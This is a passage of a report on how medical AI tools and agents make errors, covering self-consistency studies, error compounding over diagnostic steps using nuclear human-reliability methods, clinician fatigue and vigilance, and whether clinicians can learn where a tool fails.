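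Researchers gave 12 tests of self-consistency to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared the scores with how often each model repeated mistakes from a collection of clinical errors confirmed by physicians. More self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjustment for their accuracy on exam questions. Within a single model, though, consistency on a concept did not predict whether the model would make mistakes involving that concept.

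The comparison between models covers only ten models, and the link is not especially strong after accounting for that small number (p = 0.036). The comparison also can't show that consistency causes mistakes. The result within models matters more for supervision, because a clinician generally has one tool and needs to know which of its answers to doubt. Self-consistency did not help identify those answers, but other features of a case might, so this result does not prove that the remaining errors are scattered.

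### When models vary less than physicians

Models did better than physicians on one measure in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026). The study reused a 2017 survey in which 137 primary care physicians rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to discuss each of 12 or 13 preventive services with two hypothetical patients. Seven models took the same survey 137 times each, each time as a different simulated physician with a stated age, sex and level of experience.

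The researchers measured spread by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average. The median standard deviation ranged from 0.40 to 0.55 for the models and from 0.77 to 1.39 for the physicians, depending on the patient and the length of the visit. Both groups' ratings varied more when the visit was short.

This is evidence in the models' favour. If a health system gave everyone the same tool and followed its advice, a patient's care would depend less on which doctor was on duty. But the comparison is between 137 physicians and one model playing 137 roles. The physicians' spread includes level noise and stable pattern noise, the lasting differences between one doctor and another, which cannot arise within a single model. A fairer test of self-contradiction would be to ask the same physician about the same patient twice, as the 1982 survey of surgeons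 did, and compare the physician's reversals with a model's.

The models' agreement also had a drawback, because they shared a weakness on lifestyle advice. The physicians were divided over advice on diet, exercise or weight, and 38% of them rated it 4 or 5, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians. Avnat and colleagues consider this a blind spot that doctors already have and the models make worse. However, several models chose services that would add more years of life per choice than the physicians' selections.

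### How far the figures reach

These studies tested models of very different ages and sizes, and some scored answers that are a long way from a diagnosis.

| Study | Newest or strongest models tested | What the model had to produce | Runs of each identical input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landon and colleagues | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 | Yes-or-no management decision | 5 |
| Alkaeed and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | Exam answer | 1, without sampling |
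| Hariprasad | Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B | Exam answer | 1, at temperature zero |
| Panda and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hospitalisation risk score | 5 |
| Mancoridis and Hitzig | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | Judgment of its own output | 1, with 200 tests run 5 times |
| Avnat and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Priority ratings | 1 for each of 137 simulated physicians |

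Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are the most recent of these models, and all three already have successors. The results from Landon and colleagues are for models from the spring of 2025 and may be of little use in judging what the same companies sell now.

Mancoridis and Hitzig provide the best hint about newer systems. When they reran 200 of their tests five times with identical prompts, an average of 92% of runs gave the most common result, compared with 85% for Landon and colleagues' 24 sets, calculated in the same way. This difference is not evidence of a trend, because the tasks have little in common. Many of the 200 tests had nothing to do with medicine, whereas Landon and colleagues picked decisions on which disagreement was likely.

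Five runs are also too few to reveal rare errors. Suppose a tool misses an aortic dissection on 5% of runs for a particular patient. All five runs will be correct 77% of the time, and the tool will look consistent. A tester would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the miss at least once. Testing many patients five times each can still give a good estimate of the tool's average error rate, but it won't reliably identify which patients are at risk.

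Answers may also be more or less stable on real records than on written cases. Landon and colleagues kept their cases as brief as a busy doctor's query and think fuller clinical detail might have made the answers more stable. Real records contain that detail, but also plenty of irrelevant material of the kind Panda and colleagues added to their invented patients. Studies of short vignettes can't show whether the extra detail or the irrelevant material has the larger effect.

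## What happens to errors over a long chain of steps

In most of these studies, a model gave a single answer. An agent such as MIRA instead takes a history, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results come in. It can make a mistake at any of these steps, and an early mistake can affect everything after it.

### The arithmetic of a chain

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 20-step chain without an error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818), and a 100-step chain only 37% of the time. If a checker catches and corrects half of the errors, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls to 0.5%, and about 90% of 20-step chains finish correctly (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905).

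This calculation makes three assumptions that don't fit diagnosis well: that every step is equally reliable, that slips are independent, and that any uncorrected slip ruins the diagnosis.

If the average failure rate stays the same, unequal steps barely change the share of chains that finish without a slip, but they matter a lot for where a checker should look. Suppose 19 of the steps fail 0.1% of the time and one fails 18.1% of the time, so the average is still 1%. About 80% of chains then finish without a slip. If the checker knows which step is weak, catching half of the slips there raises this to 89%, nearly as good as catching half of the slips at every step in the original chain.

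Slips may also cluster. At the extreme, all 20 steps would go wrong in the same 1% of cases, and the other 99% would contain no slips. More realistically, one slip causes others. If an agent misreads a blood result at step 5, later steps work from the wrong value. The chance of completing all 20 steps without an error is still 82% if each step is 99% reliable when every earlier step is right. But the failed cases will contain several errors that are consistent with one another, which makes them harder to spot.

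It is usually too pessimistic to assume that any slip leads to a wrong diagnosis, because an agent can order an unnecessary test or forget to ask about smoking and still reach the right one. If only one slip in four would change the diagnosis, about 95% of 20-step chains would end correctly even if nobody checked them.

### How engineers estimate human error in a chain

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem when they tried to estimate how often operators' mistakes would contribute to an accident. In human reliability analysis, they assign a probability to each possible error and combine the probabilities over a whole task. One of the main methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* is the source for THERP's methods and estimated error probabilities.

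In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) describe how an analyst breaks a task into separate actions and draws a tree that splits into success and failure at each one. The analyst looks up a basic error probability for each action and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. She then allows for dependence, which is how much one failure raises the chance of another, and for recovery factors, such as an alarm or a second operator, which give somebody another chance to notice an error.

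THERP has five levels of dependence. If N is the probability that the second person or action would fail alone, these formulas give the probability that it fails once the first has failed.

| Dependence | Formula | If N = 0.01 | If N = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
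| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even low dependence puts a floor of 5% under the chance that the second check fails, however careful the checker is.

Bell and Swain work through an example of a small reactor coolant leak. An operator has a 0.006 probability of misreading a pressure chart, which they multiply by five for stress to get 0.03. A second operator is in the room, but he is on the telephone directing a colleague and mostly relies on the first. Bell and Swain therefore assume high dependence between the two, which gives the second operator a 51.5% chance of missing the first's error. The probability that the error goes uncorrected is 0.03 × 0.515, or about 0.015. If the two operators were equally reliable and fully independent, it would be 0.0009, about 17 times lower.

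The control-room tree contains 27 possible errors. In the example, the system analyst decides that 16 of them would not contribute to a system failure and sets two aside for separate study. With the remaining nine, the crew succeeds 91.8% of the time. Adding an alarm that reminds the crew to act when a water tank runs low helps with only one of the nine errors and raises the success rate to 92.7%. Replacing the pressure chart with a digital meter and making a confusing graph easier to read improves the two most error-prone steps and raises the rate further, to 95.8%.

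The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is quicker to use. It has nine generic types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and 38 error-producing conditions that can multiply it. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, give maximum multipliers of about 17 for unfamiliarity with the task, 11 for time pressure and 1.4 for boredom. They also propose adding distraction, with a maximum of 4. The analyst judges how much of each maximum effect applies:

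multiplier = (maximum − 1) × proportion + 1

Suppose a task has a nominal error probability of 0.003, and the analyst thinks that 40% of the time-pressure effect and 50% of the distraction effect apply. These give multipliers of 5 and 2.5, so the estimate is 0.003 × 5 × 2.5 = 0.0375. If a colleague put time pressure at 80%, her estimate would be 0.0675. Multiplying the conditions also treats them as independent, although a rushed clinician is probably distracted too.

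The evidence behind the multipliers varies in quality. Bell and Williams assessed about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable data on the conditions. They concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions were fit for purpose, but that includes conditions for which they found no new evidence. Williams created HEART, so the review was not independent. They found only one relevant new study on the effect of having more team members than a task needs, in which people failed their driving tests more often when another candidate was present.

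These methods suit erratic errors in that an analyst can estimate how often slips occur without predicting any particular one. But the published probabilities do not apply to diagnostic AI. HEART's conditions describe people, and THERP's figures mostly cover people following rules. Bell and Swain warned that relatively little information existed on errors of interpretation and decision-making, which matter most in diagnosis. More than 40 years later, Yang and Park (2026) returned to the dependence formulas in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. A hospital would have to measure an AI agent's error rates and dependence itself, but could still use the tree to organise them.

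### From history to revised diagnosis

Suppose an agent handles the 61-year-old man with chest pain, who has an aortic dissection. The following probabilities are illustrative.

- **History:** The agent records that the pain has spread to his back on 95% of runs.
- **Test:** If it has recorded the back pain, it orders a CT scan of the aorta on 98% of runs. If it hasn't, it orders the scan on only 40%.
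- **Revised diagnosis:** With the scan report available, it ranks dissection first 99% of the time. Without the scan, it stays with a heart attack.

The agent gets every step right on 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 92.2% of runs. On another 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.99 = 2.0%, it misses the back pain but orders the scan anyway and reaches the right diagnosis, so the scan acts as a recovery factor for a poor history. Together, these make up 94.1% of runs (summed before rounding).

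The other 5.9% of runs end with the wrong diagnosis. In 3.0% of runs the agent misses the back pain and never orders the scan, in 1.9% it records the back pain but doesn't order the scan, and in 1.0% it has the scan report but draws the wrong conclusion. About half of the wrong diagnoses begin with an error in the history, two steps before the agent gives its answer.

If a physician reviewed each run independently of the agent and missed 20% of each kind of error, 1.2% of runs would end with an uncorrected wrong diagnosis. But if she reads only the agent's record, she will not see the back pain, which is missing from it. THERP's high-dependence formula gives her a 60% chance of missing that error. The other errors are easier to see because the evidence is in the record, so low dependence and a 24% chance of missing them seem reasonable. The share of runs that end with an uncorrected wrong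 diagnosis is then 3.0% × 0.60 + 2.9% × 0.24, or about 2.5%, roughly double the first estimate. If she takes the history herself, it falls to about 1.3%.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The "Hot Mess" paper by Hägele and colleagues (January 2026) examined whether the kind of errors models make changes as they work for longer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about how an AI should behave, as well as using tools to fix software bugs (SWE-bench). They generally collected at least 30 answers per question. None of the tasks involved diagnosing a patient, and the models date from 2025.

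The researchers sorted the questions by a model's average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups, and calculated each group's error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance. They measured length in tokens for the written questions and in actions for the software bugs. They scored each attempted bug fix by which of the software's tests it passed, so two failed attempts could count as inconsistent if they failed different tests.

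Error-incoherence rose with length for every model and task Hägele and colleagues measured, though at different rates. On the software bugs, o4-mini's error-incoherence started higher than o3-mini's but rose less steeply. In a February 2026 summary, they said their most robust finding was that variance dominates on long tasks.

Accumulating slips could produce such a rise, but only if the model also makes some consistent errors. For example, a model might always get 20% of questions wrong because it lacks the knowledge, and on the rest have a 1% chance at each step of a slip that makes the answer wrong. With one step per question, its error-incoherence (the share of its error that comes from variance) is 0.04. With 20 steps, it is 0.34, and accuracy falls from 79% to 65%. If random slips were the model's only errors, error-incoherence would instead fall from 0.99 to 0.82, because for such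 a model it equals one minus the error rate. Accumulating slips would therefore cause more errors over a longer chain, but variance would not always account for a larger share of the error.

### Whether length is the cause

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so length may be a sign of difficulty. Hägele and colleagues tried to separate the two by splitting a model's answers to each GPQA question at its median reasoning length for that question. For each software bug, they split the model's attempts at the median number of actions. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, while average accuracy was similar in both halves. Differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain this, because both halves contain the same questions.

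But the split does not show that slips accumulated over the longer answers, because those answers should then also have been less accurate. The results fit better with a model that is right equally often in its longer answers but varies more when it is wrong. Suppose a model's shorter answers to one question are right 60% of the time and otherwise always name the same wrong option. Its longer answers are also right 60% of the time, but the wrong ones divide equally between two options. Under the Brier version of the formula, total error is 0.80 in both halves, but variance rises from 0.48 to 0.56 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.7.

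The questions themselves could explain why answers vary more after longer arguments. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two options, while a long one can be made for several, so any model or person might give more varied answers after a longer argument. Comparing shorter and longer arguments on the same question cannot rule this out, because the comparison doesn't change which options a long argument could support.

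A model may also give a longer answer because it is already unsure. The researchers did not randomly assign answers to be long or short in the split, but they did vary how much each model could reason, using the companies' settings. Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think this is because larger budgets let models backtrack and correct mistakes more, though the companies do not disclose how the settings work.

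This makes it unlikely that longer reasoning is harmful in itself. An unusually long run for a given case might still be a warning sign, but a clinician would need several runs of the same case to recognize one. The result also comes from science questions and software bugs, so it may not hold for patients.

### Several failures in one score

Another objection is that error-incoherence groups together failures with different causes. An agent may record the back pain at the start and then fail to use it after working through pages of test results. On another run, it may never ask where the pain spread. Both runs can end with the same wrong diagnosis, but repeating the key findings just before the decision could fix only the first. In the second, the agent needed a prompt to look for missing information. If neither change helps, the agent may have had all the relevant facts and weighed them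 badly.

In the paper's defence, error-incoherence measures how much results vary, and Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanisms. The objection still limits how a hospital can use the score, because two agents with the same error-incoherence may need different fixes. The score also misses some failures to seek information. An agent that never asks about back pain makes the same mistake on every run, so its error is systematic and counts as bias.

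Hägele and colleagues say that variance tends to build up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it, which is a general reason to expect trouble in long tasks. Averaging several answers is one correction, but they point out that it is often impractical when an agent acts in the world, because nobody can reset the situation and try again. A hospital could rerun an agent's reasoning about the man with chest pain, but it could not take back a dose of anti-clotting medication.

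### Larger models

Larger models made fewer errors, but those errors were not reliably more consistent. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy improved with size in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, although the rise was noisy. Bias also shrank faster than variance with size on the hardest questions.

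A simpler experiment gave a clearer result. The researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a mathematical procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Error-incoherence rose as the models took more steps. Larger models got closer to the lowest point overall, but variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. They seemed to learn the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably. The task had one well-defined goal and no conflicting evidence, so it is very different from diagnosis.

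The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Because the survey measured people's opinions, it is weak evidence about how a diagnostic tool will fail.

A hospital that upgrades to a larger model can probably expect fewer errors. But it should not assume that the remaining errors on hard cases will be easier to predict, especially since the Qwen3 comparison covered only one model family, up to 32 billion parameters.

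### Accuracy and consistency in diagnostic agents

An agent can become less accurate over a long case without becoming less consistent. If it settles on a heart attack early and interprets every later result to fit that diagnosis, it may be wrong in the same way on every run. In the median split, by contrast, accuracy was similar but errors were less consistent. A study of diagnostic agents therefore has to measure both accuracy and consistency.

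MIRA's 88.9% accuracy is for whole cases and is a poor guide to the reliability of each step. It would imply about 99.4% reliability per step if every case took 20 steps and any slip led to a wrong diagnosis. But an agent can recover from some slips, and the number of steps depends on whether a tester counts a history as one step or as 30 questions. MIRA was less accurate on pneumonia than on appendicitis, which suggests that some of its errors depend on the disease. The difference does not show that pneumonia cases took longer, or whether a second run would have reached the same diagnosis.

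AMIE's results have the same limit, because each patient had only one conversation with it before the appointment. A second conversation might have led to different questions and a different list.

Accuracy can also improve as a case goes on, because extra evidence can outweigh the extra opportunities for error. The models that Rao and colleagues tested did much better on the final diagnosis than on the differential diagnosis. However, the researchers supplied the extra evidence, so the models did not have to find it. An agent that doesn't think of dissection may never order the scan that would reveal it. These results are therefore weak evidence of whether agents recover from their own early mistakes.

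To see how errors change with the number of steps, testers could run each case many times from the first question, record the number of steps and the final diagnosis, and compare shorter and longer runs for the same patient. A simulated hospital like MIRA's suits this test because repeated runs put no patient at risk. But a language model plays MIRA's patients, and its answers may also vary from run to run. Testers would need to keep the patient's answers the same or measure how much they change before attributing all of the inconsistency to the agent.

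## What fatigue does to errors and to those who check for them

People also become less consistent when they work for too long, a problem psychologists have studied since the 1940s. A tired person's errors resemble erratic ones, so they can be compared with those of AI agents on long tasks. The clinician who checks a tool's output may also be tired, or may have been checking for so long that her attention has slipped.

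### How performance breaks down without sleep

People who have gone without sleep can still do most tasks, but they struggle to do them steadily for more than a few minutes. *Sustained attention performance during sleep deprivation* (Doran, Van Dongen and Dinges, 2001) measured this unsteadiness in 13 people who stayed awake for 88 hours and took a ten-minute reaction test every two hours. A comparison group of 15 took the same tests but could nap for two hours in every 12.

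People who went without sleep reacted more slowly on average, and their reactions were much more variable. After 18 hours awake, their reactions also became more variable as a ten-minute test went on. Normal, prompt responses alternated with lapses, in which they missed the signal, and with false responses when there was no signal.

Doran and colleagues call their explanation state instability. The drive to fall asleep competes with the effort to stay alert, and the balance shifts within seconds, so the person is neither fully awake nor asleep. Lapses and false responses rose together (r = 0.85), which they take as a sign that people were trying to compensate. Someone who had stopped trying would presumably miss signals without also making more false responses.

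An average can hide this pattern. Suppose a rested person always reacts in 250 milliseconds, and a tired person reacts just as fast 90% of the time but takes 1,000 milliseconds the other 10%. The tired person's average is 325 milliseconds, which looks like a general slowdown. A supervisor who watched five responses would see nothing wrong 59% of the time.

A tired person's lapses are erratic because nothing about a signal explains whether they will miss it, but the frequency of lapses is partly predictable. According to *Dynamics of neurobehavioral performance variability under forced desynchrony* (Zhou, Ferguson et al., 2011), the state-instability hypothesis implies that variability in performance depends on time awake, the body clock and time on task. A hospital can therefore expect more misread scans at 5 a.m. from radiologists who have been awake for 20 hours, and it can reduce these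 errors through scheduling even though it cannot predict which scans they will misread.

### Tired radiologists

Reaction tests require no medical knowledge, and 88 hours is far longer than any shift. *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2010) tested a task closer to clinical work. Forty radiologists and trainees examined 60 sets of bone images, half of them showing fractures, both before and after a day's work.

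Accuracy, measured as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after it. This means that, given one case with a fracture and one without, readers would rate the fracture as more suspicious 88.5% of the time before work and 85.2% of the time after it. HealthLeaders reports that reading times did not change, though the researchers had expected tired readers to take longer to compensate. The readers' eyes also focused less accurately after work, but not more variably, so a day's reading seems to have caused a steady focusing error more than an unstable one.

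Other laboratory results are mixed. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes a study of lung nodules in which trainees' accuracy fell from 79% to 75% after a day's work, while experienced radiologists' did not fall significantly. In another study, 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours were as good at detecting major fractures as a fresh comparison group. The largest fall, from 0.926 to 0.806, came after an overnight shift, but only 12 radiologists took part.

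*Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018) examined long shifts in everyday practice, using 2,922,377 examinations from a teleradiology company, whose radiologists read scans remotely. Second readings and other quality checks had found 4,294 major discrepancies, a rate of 0.15%. These errors occurred on average nine hours into a shift and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. Shifts with at least one such error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. Errors did not increase significantly with the number of consecutive days worked.

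The difference in volume looks like strong evidence of fatigue, but a busy shift offers more chances for error even if radiologists never tire. If every examination carried the same small risk, the average volume of shifts with an error would be roughly:

average volume + (variance of volume ÷ average volume)

The standard deviation was 60.24 examinations, so the formula gives 67.6 + 60.24² ÷ 67.6, or about 121, which is almost exactly what Hanna and colleagues observed. Their comparison therefore does not show that radiologists make more errors per examination on busy shifts.

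The late peak is more suggestive, though the number of errors each hour also depends on how many scans radiologists read. Health Imaging notes that teleradiology probably involves more overnight and urgent work than usual, so the results may not apply to an ordinary hospital department.

Some smaller studies do compare error rates. Neuroradiologists at one large US academic centre made 1.59 errors per 1,000 examinations on shifts with up to 26 examinations and 2.58 on busier ones. The researchers chose the cut-off that best separated the two groups, which tends to exaggerate the difference. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a study of ten trainees on long shifts, in which major discrepancies rose from 1% of reports to 2% in the last two hours. However, *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* reports no significant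 increase in errors on evening or night shifts.

On this evidence, accuracy probably falls after very long or overnight shifts. An ordinary working day seems to have a small effect, and perhaps none on some tasks. None of these studies shows whether tired radiologists' errors are erratic, because testing that would require a tired radiologist to read the same case several times.

### Watching for rare errors

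Even a rested clinician can miss an error because she has been watching for too long. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) traces research on it to 1943, when the British air force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock-like hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Detection fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that.

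The US National Academies estimate that detection falls by about 10% in the first half hour. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* cites later work in which the decline began within five minutes on some tasks. A modest fall in detection can mean a large rise in missed errors. If a clinician goes from catching 80% of a tool's errors to catching 70%, the share she misses rises by half, from 20% to 30%.

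Psychologists still disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they watch. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may see the signal but want more evidence before reporting it. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, describes two experiments published in 1963 that reached opposite conclusions on this point. It adds that watchers may stop attending to the display, which is hard to distinguish from a combination of the first two explanations. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), an editorial for a collection of recent studies, still treats the cause as unresolved.

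A clinician who notices that an AI-generated diagnosis fits poorly but lets it pass needs a lower threshold for raising doubts, while one whose mind has wandered may need a break. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment described in the same review, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also helped considerably. On this evidence, hospitals should not expect much from reminding clinicians to review AI output carefully.

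Radiologists sometimes show a similar decline within a single session. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six studies in which readers examined between 27 and 100 cases per session. Sensitivity fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 over 100 sets of chest CT images. Sensitivity barely changed over 60 bone X-rays, but specificity rose by 27 points. Both measures improved in sessions of 27 mammograms. In every study, at least 41% of cases were abnormal, far more than in routine screening.

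A much larger trial found no decline in vigilance during routine screening. CO-OPS, which Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe, covered more than a million women in England's breast-screening programme. Two readers examined each batch of about 35 mammograms. In half of the pairs, both readers worked in the same order, so any loss of vigilance would affect the same cases. In the other pairs, one reader worked backwards. These pairs should have found more cancers if readers became less vigilant, but the detection rates were almost identical (odds ratio 1.01). Readers also recalled fewer women for further tests as a batch went on, which suggests that their recalls became more accurate.

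The trial's results are reassuring for short batches read by specialists. Checking AI output may be harder because the errors can take many forms and may be rare. People find a smaller share of abnormal cases when those cases are uncommon, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. If only one AI output in 50 is wrong, a clinician may expect the next one to be fine. In baggage screening, short periods with many targets removed the effect. A hospital could try something similar by adding known errors to a clinician's review queue.

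AHRQ uses "vigilance decrement" to describe clinicians becoming less watchful because a tool rarely makes mistakes. That is closer to automation complacency, which means monitoring a system poorly because it has been reliable. The distinction matters because a break can help clinicians who have been watching for too long, but it doesn't give them a new reason to doubt a tool they trust.

AI could also change how tiring the work is. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest that if software removed the straightforward normal scans, the remaining cases would be harder and more tiring, but radiologists might detect more disease because abnormalities would be more common. *Radiologist burnout* points out that normal scans also give radiologists a chance to recalibrate. Reducing the number of scans may therefore not reduce fatigue by the same proportion.

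### Shorter shifts and better handovers

Shortening shifts seems an obvious remedy, and an early trial found large benefits. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of interns, or first-year doctors, in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, they worked up to 34 hours at a stretch and about 80 hours a week. The new schedule limited shifts to about 16 hours and the week to about 63. Each intern worked one schedule in each unit, assigned at random. Physicians followed the interns day and night to record errors, and two reviewers who did not know the schedule judged each incident.

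The interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the new one. The relative difference was much larger for serious diagnostic errors, at 18.6 and 3.3 per 1,000 patient-days. Those rates correspond to only about 24 and 3 errors, so the ratio is uncertain. Preventable injuries did not differ significantly, but the trial was far too small to detect a plausible difference.

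The new schedule also used four interns where the old one had used three. Staffing turned out to matter in a 2020 trial that some of the same researchers ran in six US paediatric intensive care units. Residents on shifts of up to 16 hours made serious errors more often than those on shifts of 24 hours or more (97.1 versus 79.0 per 1,000 patient-days), but they also had more patients each (an average of 8.8 versus 6.7). French staffing advice, *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, notes that the difference in errors disappeared after adjustment for the number of patients per doctor.

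Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* reports that the units where residents had the most patients fared worst. Before the trial began, one unit had four or five patients per resident and another had ten. The 2004 trial, by contrast, had kept workload constant. Workload is a convincing explanation, but adjusting for it cannot prove this, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of patients. The trial also does not show that shorter shifts would have reduced errors if there had been enough staff.

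Other trials also had disappointing results. The French guidelines cite a comparison of 12-, 16- and 24-hour shifts in intensive care that found no difference in adverse events. The iCOMPARE trial found no change in deaths among medical patients when hospitals limited first-year residents' shifts. Death counts can miss the effects of fatigue, since staff catch many errors and most of the rest do not kill anyone. However, *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* warns against assuming that fewer potential errors will mean fewer harmed patients, and argues that much of the evidence against long hours comes from laboratory tests.

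Shorter shifts also create more handovers, where the incoming doctor may miss important information. To limit this risk, Landrigan and colleagues gave interns on both schedules a handover template and gave those on the new schedule an hour of overlap in the evening. The overlap may account for some of the improvement, so the trial cannot isolate the benefit of extra sleep.

I-PASS is a standard format for handovers. The departing doctor describes how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and explains what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the key points back. In a study of nine paediatric training programmes, medical errors fell by 23% after the programmes adopted I-PASS. The study compared errors before and after the change, so other improvements during those months could explain part of the fall.

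### How far the comparison with AI holds

Sleep-deprived people become less consistent during a ten-minute test, much as AI models' errors became less consistent over longer reasoning in the study by Hägele and colleagues. But sleep-deprived people also performed worse overall, whereas the models' longer answers to a given question were about as accurate as their shorter ones.

The causes differ too. A language model does not need sleep, and its parameters normally stay the same while hospitals use it. If each case starts in a new session, its thousandth case of the night begins from the same state as its first. Within a case, the text it works from changes as the patient's answers, test results and the model's own output are added. An agent that waits six hours for a blood result can resume with the same text, while one that reads 200 pages of notes in a minute may have much more to lose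 track of. Limiting an agent's working hours would therefore be pointless, but limiting its steps or the length of the text it works from might help.

A tired person's lapse can pass within seconds, and the person may respond normally to the next signal, whereas an AI agent's mistake can stay in its record and distort every later step. Tired people may also know that they are tired, as the radiologists in Krupinski's study did when they reported more fatigue after work, but a clinician gets no comparable warning from a model's fluent answer.

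People need hours of sleep to recover, whereas a new session immediately returns a model to its starting state. This removes problems caused by a long record, but a model can be inconsistent from the start. Landon and colleagues found inconsistency even though they used a new session for every query. Starting a new session also discards useful findings unless someone passes them on.

### Which remedies carry over

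Shorter tasks should help only if an agent becomes less reliable as its record grows. Suppose it has a 0.5% chance of an error at each of its first ten steps and a 1.5% chance at each of the next ten. It would complete all 20 without an error 82% of the time. If starting a new session for the second half restored the lower rate, the figure would rise to 90%. The handover would cancel this gain if it lost or distorted something important more than 9.6% of the time. If the risk were the same at every step, splitting the task would not help, and any handover errors would make the result worse.

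A structured handover should therefore include the findings, their sources, the tests still pending and the questions nobody has asked. If the first session hands over only "probable heart attack" for the man with chest pain, the second has little reason to consider an aortic dissection. Including the original notes would let it detect the back pain, but would make the handover longer. The second session could also follow the I-PASS practice of repeating key points back by restating the case for a clinician to compare with the patient's own account.

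The trials of shifts, breaks and handovers involved people, so they cannot show whether similar changes would make diagnostic AI more reliable. A hospital could test this by running the same cases many times in one long session, in fresh sessions with the full record, and in fresh sessions with a structured summary. It would need to compare accuracy as well as consistency, because a summary that leaves out the back pain could produce the same wrong diagnosis of a heart attack in every run.

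It would also need to measure the clinician's workload. If an agent's case is split into four short sessions and a clinician has to check each handover, she has three extra reviews to do. The 2020 trial is a reason not to make that change without giving her fewer patients.

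## Whether clinicians can catch errors that have no pattern

Even a rested clinician with a manageable workload has to decide which of a tool's answers to doubt. If the tool's errors are erratic, she has to examine every answer with the same care, which people who supervise automation find hard to sustain.

### Learning where a tool fails

People who use a tool repeatedly form a mental model of what it does well and badly. For oversight, the important part of that model is the tool's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

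Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how well people learn different error boundaries. They hired workers online to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The workers could accept Marvin's judgment or press a button that supplied the right answer. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gained nothing for pressing the button. They could not judge the objects on their own, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

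In the simplest versions, Marvin was wrong about every object with two particular features and right about all the others. Workers generally learned the rule, though not quickly. For one worker, Marvin was always wrong about small circles. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of her mistakes before about round 45. She had only three features to consider and got feedback after every round. Teams scored lower when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles", or when the objects had more features.

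The researchers then made the boundary less reliable. When Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on the rest, workers still improved with practice. But the 70% version had more rounds in which Marvin was right and fewer than half of the workers trusted it. In the hardest version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't. The share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to 50%, even with practice. Anyone who knew the rule could have chosen correctly at least 85% of the time, so most of the shortfall came from workers failing to learn the rule.

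Each version had only 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. That may also have excluded people who tried but failed to learn the boundary, in which case the results are too optimistic.

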